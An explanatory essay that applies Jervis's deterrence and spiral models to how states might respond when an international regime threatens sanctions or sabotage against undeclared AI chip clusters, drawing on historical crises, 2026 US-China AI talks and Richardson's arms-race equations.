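# The deterrence model and the spiral model as predictions of how states respond to AI enforcement threats

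## Enforcement threats against AI projects and the two predictions about them

The deterrence model and the spiral model, both from the study of war and diplomacy, predict how a state responds when another state threatens it. In the deterrence model, conflict starts when a state looks weak to rivals seeking gains, so firm threats restrain those rivals. In the spiral model, conflict starts when a state threatens others that are already frightened, which then arm themselves and provoke further threats.

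Both models are decades older than modern AI. They are relevant to it because some researchers want states to agree on limits to AI development, and such an agreement needs a way to deal with members that break it, usually a threat. An *AI regime* here means the member states and bodies that run such an agreement. An *enforcement threat* is a stated intention to punish or disable an AI project if a state breaks the limits or keeps breaking them. The threatener issues the threat, and the target is the state that receives it. The deterrence model predicts that the target will stop its project, while the spiral model predicts that it will hide the project and speed it up.

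### What an agreement would limit

Developers make a large AI system in a training run, which processes data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction likely if AI development continues on its present course. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they call on governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop work on the most capable systems on demand. Using it would begin a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last decades while researchers learn how to proceed safely.

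A milder agreement could cap the size of training runs without restricting smaller ones. Either way, chips are the obvious thing to count. Frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, so rival states can probably see a large project today and could interfere with it, though Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. An agreement might therefore require members to declare any large concentration of chips. It might also restrict research that improves algorithms. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer chips, so a cap on chips becomes less effective over time unless the agreement covers this research too, but the research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

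A member could have several reasons to cheat. AI progress might give one country a decisive military advantage, and a government may want that advantage. A government without that ambition may still start a secret project as insurance if it suspects that a rival has kept one going. A government may also want the economic benefits that a limit delays, and a company may exceed the limit without its government's approval.

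These motives are hard to tell apart from outside. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump said of the American lead over China that "we're going to keep it that way", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he said that he did not want to put the country "in a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). He was turning down limits rather than breaking them. But the first remark is about holding a lead and the second is about the fear of losing it, and a foreign government has to guess which motive is stronger.

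### What a regime could threaten

The mildest measure is a demand for inspection, which would leave the target with less secrecy. The next is sanctions, in which a regime's members stop selling chips to the target or cut off its trade and finance more widely. A regime could go further and disable the project, either by sabotage, such as a cyberattack that corrupts a training run or damages a data centre's power supply, or by openly using force against the building.

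Barnett and Scher describe four possible futures, including a "Threat of Sabotage" world with no general halt, in which AI advances slowly because countries threaten to wreck one another's projects. They liken it to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Projects in this world need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing a system, but not so much that rival governments can't monitor and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher judge the risk of war to be high in this world and low under a coordinated halt. They list whether sabotage would lead to further escalation as an open research question, and the deterrence and spiral models make different predictions about it.

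Chip export controls are the closest thing to enforcement that states practise today. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Washington restricts China's access to certain advanced processors, and that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department added limits on Chinese firms that rent computing power in overseas data centres. Unlike an enforcement threat, these measures do not enforce an agreement, and they apply whether or not a Chinese project crosses an agreed line.

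China's response to US chip export controls is ambiguous. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can get under licence, while they try to build their own supply. He guessed that they were many years behind. Supporters of the deterrence model can take that gap as success, while supporters of the spiral model can answer that the pressure is creating a chip industry that no outsider will be able to cut off. A passing remark by one official is not enough evidence to decide between the two models.

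### State B, and the difference between deterring and compelling

In a hypothetical case, State B has joined a regime that limits AI development and requires members to declare their large chip clusters (sets of chips wired together to work on one training run). The regime suspects B of running an undeclared cluster and has evidence but no proof. It tells B to shut the cluster down and threatens sanctions if B refuses. If the cluster is still running after that, the regime will disable it.

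Before B installed the first chip, the regime's general warning to all members was meant to deter them from starting. Now the regime is telling B to stop something it has already started. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, named this second kind of threat *compellence* in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and scholars of coercion have generally considered it harder than deterrence.

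Complying would be difficult for B partly because it would be visible. A state that is deterred by a threat does nothing and can always claim it never planned to act, but B would have to switch off a working cluster after a public ultimatum, and its leaders would have to explain that at home. B has also already spent the money and may be close to a result, and people usually fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

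Timing also puts the regime at a disadvantage. A deterrent warning can stand for years without anyone acting, but a demand to stop needs a deadline, because otherwise B can delay its answer until the training run is finished. B can also offer part of what the regime wants, such as declaring some of the chips, and leave the threatener to decide whether the rest is worth a confrontation.

B will comply only if it believes that doing so will spare it the punishment, so the threat also has to come with a believable promise to that effect, called an *assurance*. This is unusually difficult in an AI case because B must show inspectors where its chips are to prove that it has stopped, and the threatening state could use those locations to choose targets. If the suspicion is wrong, B has no cluster to shut down and can satisfy the regime only by opening site after site to inspection.

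The two kinds of threat can overlap in practice. An ultimatum ordering B to shut down its cluster may also deter B from enlarging it, and may deter other members that are watching. A regime could therefore have reasons to threaten B even if it doubts that B will yield.

### The two forecasts

According to the deterrence model, B built the cluster because it wanted the advantage of a powerful system and thought the regime was unlikely to penalize it. A clear and believable threat makes the expected penalty outweigh that advantage. B then shuts the cluster down, perhaps claiming a misunderstanding, and other members that were considering the same thing drop the idea. If the regime hesitates instead, B adds more chips to the cluster.

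On the spiral model, B built the cluster because it feared that another member was cheating or that B would fall behind for good. Its leaders conclude from the ultimatum that the other members are ready to cripple B, which is roughly what they had feared. They spread the chips over smaller sites and speed up the training run to finish before anyone can disable it. The regime discovers the dispersal, takes it as proof of bad intent, and escalates its threat.

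Both models come from the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for an American foreign policy course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a compact version. (Jervis wrote only of "deterrence"; the handout presents his ideas about it as a second model.) In this version, each model explains the outbreak of war as the result of a mistake.

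In the spiral model, the mistake is to punish a state in the belief that this will improve its behaviour, when it makes that behaviour worse. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to yield in the belief that yielding will improve it. A state that has won one concession expects more, so it may dismiss a later warning that is serious. If the regime let B's first cluster pass, B would build another. The regime would then issue a real ultimatum, B would take it for a bluff, and the regime would carry it out. Weakness at the start would have led to the same strike that, in the spiral model, can result from too much firmness.

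The models do not cover every case. According to the MIT handout, threats and concessions sometimes both work and sometimes both fail. If a company ran the cluster without its government's knowledge, B might be glad to close it however the regime asked. If B were days from finishing, perhaps nothing would stop it. But according to the handout, one approach often works where the other does harm, and in those cases a regime that misjudges B and acts on that judgement makes things worse.

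### International AI agreements in late 2026

As of late 2026, no international agreement caps training runs or chip clusters and threatens states that exceed the cap. No real state is in State B's position, so evidence for either prediction has to come from other weapons and other disputes. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

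Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No other state is a party to the accord.

The dialogue between the United States and China dates back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that after the summit, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks. In Washington in September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And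 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and neither passage contains a limit on development or a penalty. The texts nearly match, but the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of Beijing's "AI", and puts the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, states that the first round took place in September under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and that both sides have confirmed 27 November for the next. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, described the coming round as set for that month. Abiri observes that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and he wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

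*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. Such a dialogue is closer to a remedy for spirals than to a means of enforcement, and its value as a remedy depends on details. Stephen Wu, an investor cited by The Straits Times, asked whether the agreed text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line.

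Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and expect to meet once more at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

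The meeting did produce one new understanding. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not authorise major operations alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that China's account mentions keeping the technology under human control but names no limits on military systems. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or which operations count as major.

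## The deterrence model and its premises

Applied to State B, the deterrence model is an argument with five premises:

1. B expects to gain by breaking the limits.
2. B weighs that gain against the punishment it expects.
3. B reads concessions as weakness and asks for more.
4. B believes that the regime will carry out its threat.
5. B expects the regime to spare it if it complies.

If B wants the gain, weighs it, believes the threat and trusts that compliance will end the matter, then a large enough threat stops the violation. The premise about concessions rules out the obvious alternative of buying B off. Without that premise, a regime could offer B cheap access to declared computing power and perhaps get the same result with less danger.

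### When violation pays

In *Deterrence and Perception* (Winter 1982–83), Jervis writes that one actor deters another by convincing him that the expected punishment for an action outweighs its expected value. The expected punishment depends on how likely the punishment is and how much it would hurt. Rearranging the comparison between punishment and value gives a threshold.

Let G be B's gain from an undeclared cluster, C the cost of the punishment, and q the probability that the punishment comes. Suppose that the regime punishes B by disabling the cluster, so that B loses the gain as well. Violating then brings B (1 − q)G − qC on average, and complying brings it nothing. Violation does not pay when

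q > G / (G + C)

If the cluster is worth 10 to B and the punishment is a loss of 40, the threat deters B when the probability of punishment, q, is above 10/50, or 0.2. The regime must both detect the cluster and act, so q is the probability of detection times the probability of execution. With detection at 0.5 and execution at 0.6, q is 0.3 and B would lose 5 on average by violating, so the threat deters. If B then spreads its chips over smaller sites and detection falls to 0.3, q falls to 0.18. B would now gain 1 on average by violating, so deterrence fails even though the regime is as resolute as before. To restore it, the regime would have to raise execution above two-thirds or the punishment from 40 to about 46.

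Sanctions are a slightly weaker deterrent in this calculation because a sanctioned B keeps its cluster, so the threshold is G/C, or 0.25. Sabotage, the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, also takes away the gain.

All of these numbers represent B's beliefs. If the regime has a better way of finding chips than B suspects, that secret advantage does not deter B. Jervis also warns against relying on a narrow margin. States often try to apply just enough pressure to look serious without provoking desperation, but he doubts that they can, because the other side's expectations distort the message. In early 1965, an American official argued against sending Marines to Vietnam because their tanks would suggest a long stay, while a lightly equipped airborne brigade would signal that the United States might leave after a settlement. Jervis thinks such messages are often too subtle to be understood.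 In B's case, the margin between 0.3 and the threshold of 0.2 disappears if B puts the probability of execution at 0.4 instead of 0.6.

### Gains and losses

The premise that critics attack most is that B expects to gain. Jervis observes that a deterring state almost always thinks its adversary is tempted by the hope of gain, but the adversary often believes it will suffer grave losses unless it acts. His examples are Japan in autumn 1941 and China in autumn 1950, which both expected some kind of war and chose it anyway. Japan could avoid war with the United States only by giving up its dominance of China. China watched American troops advance through North Korea and feared they would threaten China next, although American leaders had no such plan and thought everyone knew that.

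To account for this, suppose that complying leaves B worse off by an amount L, because a rival it distrusts pulls ahead. The threshold then becomes (G + L)/(G + C). If L is 10, B needs to see a 0.4 chance of punishment before it complies, so the threat that worked at 0.3 now fails. If L is 40, as large as the punishment, the threshold reaches 1 and no threat of that size can work.

A supporter of the deterrence model can answer that fear of loss and desire for gain are sometimes the same aim. Japan, for example, feared losing a position it had taken by force. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis himself declines to call the events leading to Pearl Harbor a spiral, because the threats on both sides mostly revealed goals that were already incompatible. The answer is much less persuasive for China in 1950, which was worried about its own border. Its strength depends on whether the target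 is a greedy state, which would seek dominance even if it felt secure, or a security-seeking state, which acts only from fear.

### Weighing the punishment

B may weigh the threat and still not be deterred, because it disagrees with the regime about what counts as harm. Theodore Roosevelt warned the two sides in a Cuban conflict that he would send troops if they raided American property. Each side thought intervention would help it, so both began raiding American property. In the 1960s the United States threatened North Vietnam with a long and very destructive war. American officials worked hard to make the threat believable, but according to Jervis the difficulty was that the North preferred such a war to giving up reunification. A chip embargo could misfire in a similar way against a government that already wants its companies to buy domestic chips.

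Leaders may also weigh their options badly. Jervis cites experiments in which people gave ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer, but only about 75 percent of the ranges did. More troubling for the model, he says Japan's leaders found the American demands so intolerable that they talked themselves into expecting a limited war, the only kind they could hope to win. If B's leaders react like that, q depends on the pressure on them, and they will think punishment less likely the more they dread giving in.

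The reply is that the model only requires B to become more cautious as punishment becomes heavier or more likely, not to calculate precisely. B's mistakes can also favour the threatener. In the 1930s, British officials overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. They also believed that Germany had built its air force to destroy cities, though its main purpose was to support ground troops. Jervis calls the result "self-deterrence". B could similarly overestimate the regime's inspectors, though a regime would be foolish to rely on this.

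### Concessions

In the MIT handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a state expects further concessions because it believes its threats won the first one. But it is not clear that states reason this way. Jervis notes that scholars know little about how governments judge one another's resolve, or even whether a reputation belongs to a leader, a regime or a country. A retreat might have the opposite effect. After the United States left Indochina in 1975, it was eager to use force to free the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship, to show that it would still defend its other interests. Jervis compares this to poker, where a player caught bluffing may be less likely to bluff on the next hand, and the other players may know it. By that reasoning, if the regime let B's first cluster pass, B might take the next warning more seriously.

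The premise nevertheless looks fairly safe for State B. Jervis accepts that when a new dispute closely resembles an old one, others will probably expect the same retreat, and a dispute over a second undeclared cluster would be nearly identical to the first. The handout adds that, apart from any effect on reputation, some concessions give the other side resources it can use to take more. Tolerating a cluster does this because the cluster keeps training systems. The handout also says that yielding to a legitimate claim signals less weakness than yielding to an illegitimate one. If so, the regime could grant B a permit it is entitled to under the agreement without inviting another demand, provided B also sees the permit as its due.

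### Credibility

A threat is credible if the target believes that the threatener will carry it out. The standard objection is that punishing B would also hurt the regime's members, who would lose trade or risk a war, and B knows this. The regime might try to commit itself by announcing that its reputation depends on acting. Jervis doubts that announcements always help. A public commitment has some force if observers judge a state by whether it usually keeps its word, but not if they look only at whether it stood firm or retreated in the past. A new AI regime has no record for them to judge. Jervis thinks it plausible, though unproven, that a state with a poor reputation can repair it only by running an obvious risk or fighting a damaging conflict.

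Expecting some punishment may also not be enough to deter a state. Japan's leaders were sure that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but they doubted that it would fight an all-out war and expected a settlement that left them in control of East Asia. B could similarly be sure that sanctions will come and that members will lift them within a year.

The threatener can also misjudge how credible its threat is. In October 1962 American leaders were surprised to find Soviet missiles in Cuba. They had thought it obvious that the United States would not tolerate them, so they had made no great effort to deter the move.

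The best answer to the objection is that deterrence doesn't require certainty. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a punishment of 40, B is deterred if it thinks the chance of execution is above 0.4. Doubling the punishment to 80 lowers the threshold for q, the combined probability of detection and execution, from 0.2 to about 0.11. But a government that would believe a threat of war over a grave provocation may not believe one over a minor offence. If the heavier threat cuts B's estimate of execution from 0.6 to 0.2, q falls from 0.3 to 0.1, below the new threshold, and the regime has weakened its own deterrent.

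### Being spared

B may doubt that complying will protect it from punishment, since by then the regime will know where its chips are. If B would also lose 40 when punished after complying, then at q = 0.3 violating becomes as good as complying once B sees only a one-in-eight chance that the regime will punish it anyway. A supporter of deterrence can reply that the regime has its own interest in sparing B, since other members are watching and would have no reason to comply if it punished B anyway. How the regime could make that assurance believable is a separate problem.

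### Fashoda, 1898

The deterrence model fits some crises well. In July 1898 a small French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, a town on the upper Nile in Sudan, and claimed the region for France. A much larger British force under Lord Kitchener then arrived and asked the French to leave. MoneyWeek's *3 November 1898* reports that Kitchener declined to argue the legal points and suggested that Marchand "consider the preponderance of the force at my disposal". The two officers waited for orders while Britain readied the Royal Navy, and in November France gave way.

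France was seeking a gain, the British threat was credible, and Britain asked only for withdrawal. Jervis's reading of the crisis also fits the model. For more than a decade, French leaders had tried to rebuild their position against Germany while contesting British dominance of Egypt. They could manage a war with one of those countries but not both, and they refused to choose. Jervis writes that it took the shock of Britain's willingness to fight to make them see that they had to choose.

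Two features of the case limit its lessons for an AI regime. First, detection was certain, because Kitchener could see the French flag, so q depended only on execution. Second, Britain had warned publicly in 1895 that it would regard a French expedition to the upper Nile as an unfriendly act, but the warning did not deter France from sending one. The later ultimatum succeeded at compellence, which is supposed to be harder than deterrence.

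France's retreat also left ill feeling, and World History Encyclopedia's *Fashoda Incident* recounts that relations with Britain stayed sour until both countries decided that Germany was the real threat to them. They settled their disputes in the Entente Cordiale of 1904, which EBSCO's *Fashoda Incident* treats as the eventual outcome of the rivalry. A shared enemy explains the friendship better than Kitchener's threat does.

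### Munich, 1938

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could annex the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland, but Hitler invaded it that September. According to notes of a speech he gave to his generals in August, he called his enemies "little worms" and said that he had seen them at Munich. The speech is some of the most direct historical evidence that a leader read a concession as weakness.

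In what Jervis calls the "World War II model", an aggressor underestimates the resolve of states that want to preserve the status quo. He says this model largely underlies deterrence theory, but he thinks the war itself fits it only approximately. In his judgement, the appeasers completely misread Hitler, and their opponents failed to see that only war would stop him. Had Britain and France understood him, they would still have fought, but much earlier and on better terms. Jervis adds that almost the only account of Hitler under which deterrence could have worked is that of the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who saw him as an opportunist misled by Western acquiescence.

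Munich is strong evidence for the premise about concessions but poor evidence that a firm threat would have kept the peace. People who cite it in arguments about enforcement usually want it to support both claims.

Deterrence also failed in 1939 because Hitler did not expect a long war. By September, Jervis writes, he expected Britain and France to fight but doubted that they would continue once Poland had fallen. Winston Churchill, then out of office, had seen the problem a year earlier, when he told a German diplomat to consider where everyone would be at the end of the fourth year of a war rather than what might happen in its first months. Jervis thinks that Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, might have done better to explain why Britain had given up appeasement and why it would have to resist even from a bad military position.

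### Lebow and Stein's criticism

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, political scientists who study crises through detailed historical cases, reject more than individual premises of deterrence theory. In *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989), they attribute four assumptions to deterrence theories: a state considering a challenge chooses its means rationally, takes risks to maximise its gains, faces no domestic constraints, and knows whether it is the challenger or the defender.

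Lebow and Stein argue that the historical record contradicts these assumptions. States that take risks for gain are fairly uncommon, and leaders sometimes calculate as the theories assume and then do the opposite of what the theories predict. In 1973, for example, Egypt's leaders expected heavy losses against Israel but attacked anyway because they thought doing nothing would hurt them more at home and abroad. The assumption about roles would be especially doubtful for State B, because the regime would see itself as defending an agreement, while B might see itself as defending its position against rivals it believes are cheating. Lebow and Stein also criticize the theories for never specifying when they apply. They conclude that the theories are about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments".

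In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, published the same year, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal reply that such case studies do not show that the theory has failed. They grant that the generalisations drawn from the cases are impressive as historical insight, but deny that even the best case-study researchers' standards would make them a rival theory. Other critics objected to the choice of cases. Most of those that Lebow and Stein examined were failures of deterrence, and a collection of failures cannot show how often deterrence works. Lebow and Stein had a fair excuse, because when a warning persuades a state to do nothing, there is often no crisis to study.

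Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that states consider the likely response when they choose whether to enter a crisis. Suppose everyone knows the regime cares intensely about large undeclared clusters. Only a very determined state will build one, and it will have expected the ultimatum before it started. If the regime seems to care less, states with weaker resolve will build them too, and a firm ultimatum will surprise some of them into stopping. Threats made after a challenge therefore tend to fail where they are most credible. A run of failed ultimatums would be weak evidence of how many states the rules had deterred from building clusters.

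This answers some of the evidence against deterrence but does not save the classical theory. Lebow and Stein had a long dispute with Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who test deterrence statistically. Fearon blames the dispute on the classical theory, which both sides had used to interpret their data, although they had seemed to be disagreeing about how to classify particular crises. In *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) similarly criticize earlier statistical tests because deterrence is an interaction between two sides and the usual statistical models leave that interaction out.

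*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) also identifies a limit to Fearon's argument in nuclear crises. This kind of selection works only if the target anticipates the threat, and some nuclear threats surprised their targets. An AI regime with published rules and penalties would give B years to consider the ultimatum. If B built the cluster anyway, the ultimatum would probably not make it stop. A hidden means of sabotage might still surprise B, but it could not have deterred B from building the cluster.

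## The spiral model and its premises

The spiral model assumes that State B is motivated by fear rather than greed. Historians and political scientists had worked out most of this idea before anyone called it a spiral.

### From Herz and Butterfield to Jervis

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from anarchy, a condition in which groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack or domination, so it gathers power. This makes its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

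The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a similar idea at about the same time, by thinking about how wars look long afterwards. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published in 1950, he observes that people at war see only the enemy's sins, while later historians often find that each side was half right. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz thought fear came from living in a world where a group must "kill or perish", while Butterfield attributed it to a failure of imagination, because governments know that they mean no harm and cannot grasp that others fear them. Butterfield also saw no prospect that leaders would overcome this suspicion, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008).

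Jervis drew on both writers in the chapter of his 1976 book that set the spiral model against deterrence. His later article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) contains the standard definition of the dilemma: many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows don't threaten the neighbors, but a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

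### The loop

B builds its cluster because it is afraid, and the regime's threat makes it more afraid. The regime's members think their own aims are obviously peaceful, so they see no innocent reason for the cluster and conclude that B is hostile. They then issue a heavier threat, which gives B more reason to be afraid than it had at the start. Each of these steps can be disputed.

States driven by fear often behave like states driven by greed. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new territory that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis adds that a state's motive can seem to change depending on how far back one traces it. Then-recent scholarship suggested that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the United States over West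 Berlin, which was an offensive aim. But he probably cared about Berlin because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which were mostly defensive aims.

A supporter of the spiral model can reply that what matters in practice is whether B would stop if it felt safe. But even a state that acts out of fear might not stop, because it may be impossible to make both it and its rival feel safe. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but cannot both have it, for instance because each feels safe only with the larger army. If B and its main rival each feel safe only when they lead in AI, no promise will satisfy both. The spiral model would then be right that B acts out of fear, but conciliation, its usual remedy, would fail.

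Another objection is that fear may make a state give in, which is what the deterrence model relies on. But closing its cluster would leave B exposed to any rival with a secret project, and the regime's threat gives B further evidence that others mean it harm. Jervis argues that coercion tends to fail in the short run unless the threatener can make a breakdown of cooperation the worst outcome for the target, and that in the long run it is likely to convince the target that the threatener is aggressive. A regime with an overwhelming threat might therefore avoid the spiral for a time.

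The threatener's belief in its own innocence is well documented. In 1949, at Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, saying that any nation that felt threatened should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". The comparison would come even more naturally to a state enforcing an AI regime, since B would have accepted the rules.

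In an earlier example, from 1903, the British officer W. G. Nicholson wrote a memo assessing rival railway projects near the Persian-Afghan border. He wrote that a British line would give Britain a "defensive advantage", while a Russian line would give Russia an "offensive" one. He favoured building and never considered the case in which neither side built.

Leaders can learn to see themselves as others do. By the 1970s, Jervis reports, most American decision-makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and 36 percent of military officers thought its motives mainly defensive. But in two of the clearest cases of such understanding, both cited by Jervis, the other state went to war. The British believed in the 1930s that German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement, and the Israelis believed before the 1973 war that Egypt feared an attack.

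If the regime's members are sure that B knows they are peaceful, they can explain its cluster only as a sign of aggression. American leaders assumed China knew that their advance in Korea was no threat to it, so they attributed its intervention to unremitting hostility. Indian leaders had understood China's position in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, they saw no provocation and concluded that they could not cooperate with China in future.

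Sometimes this conclusion is right, because rising threats can reveal a conflict that already existed, as Jervis thinks they did before Pearl Harbor. The historian Patrice Higonnet argued that Britain and France blundered into the Seven Years' War (1756–63) over trivial disputes, while Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America was at stake from the start. The spiral model is compatible with such cases if it is narrowed to the claim that the regime would take B's cluster as a sign of hostility whether or not B was hostile, so the regime's alarm is poor evidence about B.

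Threatening acts also attract more attention than cooperative ones. Jervis notes that American leaders drew few conclusions when the Soviets withdrew from Finland after the Second World War, or when Moscow signed the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. If B declared half its chips, a regime worried about the other half might give B little credit for that.

The last link is the decision to threaten B again. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, explains that threateners often don't try something else after a first threat fails, because they decide that the punishment was too mild. They may be correct if the state is greedy. But a regime can see the same result, a cluster that is still running, whether its threat was too weak or backfired.

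### Why threateners misjudge their targets

Van Evera's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* contains three explanations for these mistakes, one of which is psychological. Leaders think wishfully about their own conduct, so they underestimate how aggressive it is. They also believe that circumstances, above all the other side's behaviour, forced them to act as they did, and they assume the other side knows this. When the other side reacts with hostility, they think it is only testing them and will back down once they call its bluff. This is plausible, but such biases are supposed to affect everyone, so they do not explain why some rivalries spiral and others settle down.

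The nationalism explanation allows for more differences between countries. Governments and schools teach a flattering national history, largely to encourage patriotism and sacrifice. People who grow up with it may not know that their country has injured others, so they cannot see why others would fear or resent it. An AI regime might have this problem if its leading members had restricted B's access to chips for years. They might remember the restrictions as a safety measure, while B remembered them as an attempt to hold it back.

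The remaining explanation is a false belief about how states respond to threats. Political scientists say a state "bandwagons" when it sides with a threatening power and "balances" when it resists. Leaders who expect bandwagoning threaten freely and are surprised when other states resist. Van Evera's examples of such leaders include Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and the American air force general Curtis LeMay. Jervis agrees that leading powers often underestimate resistance, although he accepts that small states sometimes side with a power they can't stop.

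These errors need different remedies. Leaders who overrate threats should study how other states have responded to threats. Leaders who misunderstand a target's interests need to learn how the target sees the world, and a more honest history of their own country would help.

### The security dilemma and provocation

States can also get into a spiral without misunderstanding each other. Van Evera describes a state that knowingly threatens others because it sees no other way to be safe, and correctly expects them to respond with hostility. He calls this a tragedy rather than a blunder. He classes it as a security dilemma and reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts caused by misperception.

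An AI regime could easily face a tragedy of this kind. It needs to be able to find and disable clusters to enforce the limits, and it could use the same ability against the clusters B has declared. The regime's members might understand B's fear perfectly and still refuse to give up their means of enforcement. Better information about B would not solve this problem, though it would correct a blunder.

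Other scholars draw the distinction differently. Booth and Wheeler use "security dilemma" for leaders' uncertainty about whether another state's weapons are defensive, and then about whether to deter or reassure that state. They call it a "security paradox" when states that want only safety make each other less safe. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. His version suits State B well, because B would have some reason to fear the regime even if neither side made a mistake. Misperception could then make that fear much worse.

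Provocation is a different reaction, in which a threat strengthens the target's resolve through anger, honour or concern for its reputation. It can happen even to a state that feels safe. Van Evera's handout describes targets as "angered or frightened" by punishment and does not distinguish anger from fear. Researchers have since tried to separate the two in experiments.

A forecast from the Korean War shows how reputation can matter without misperception. Jervis recounts that in 1953 American intelligence analysts estimated how China and the Soviet Union would react to military pressure for an armistice. They thought the communist side would probably agree if it recognised a clear choice before the pressure began, but that once it began, the communist side's prestige would be at stake and agreeing would become much harder. Similarly, a believable promise of safety might calm State B's fear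 but do little for leaders who dread looking obedient.

### What arming means for State B

In older arms races, states built ships or raised armies. B could respond to a threat in several ways, and the regime could read each of them as aggression:

- **More chips.** B adds computing power in case it loses some of its sites, but the extra chips also let it train a larger system.
- **Hidden sites.** B spreads its chips out to protect them from attack, which also makes them harder to inspect.
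- **Hardened data centres.** B moves equipment underground, installs backup power and isolates its networks, so sabotage becomes less effective.
- **Faster training.** B tries to finish before the regime acts, perhaps by cutting back on safety tests.

If the regime let B harden its declared data centres, B might feel less need for secret ones. Jervis writes that some American analysts around 1960 similarly thought both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. A less vulnerable state has less reason to fear that others will exploit it. But Jervis points out that protecting a rival also makes it harder to coerce, so a regime that relied on sabotage would weaken its own threat by allowing hardening.

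Faster training is the response with the least precedent in naval history. Others can count or sink a fleet in harbour, but B could copy a trained system and store the copy elsewhere. Destroying the cluster would then not undo the violation. Both sides would know this, so B would have a reason to hurry and the regime a reason to strike early.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, put the loop into mathematics between the world wars. Let x be the threatener's level of arms and y the target's, with x′ and y′ as the rates at which they change:

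x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

The constants k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. The constants a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains each side. The constants g and h represent grievances or ambitions that don't depend on the other side's arms. In an AI case, y could represent B's chips and protective measures, and x the regime's means of surveillance and sabotage.

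Both sides come to rest when x′ and y′ are zero, which gives

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

With positive constants, this resting point is stable when ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. If k = l = 0.5 and the other constants are all 1, each side settles at 2.

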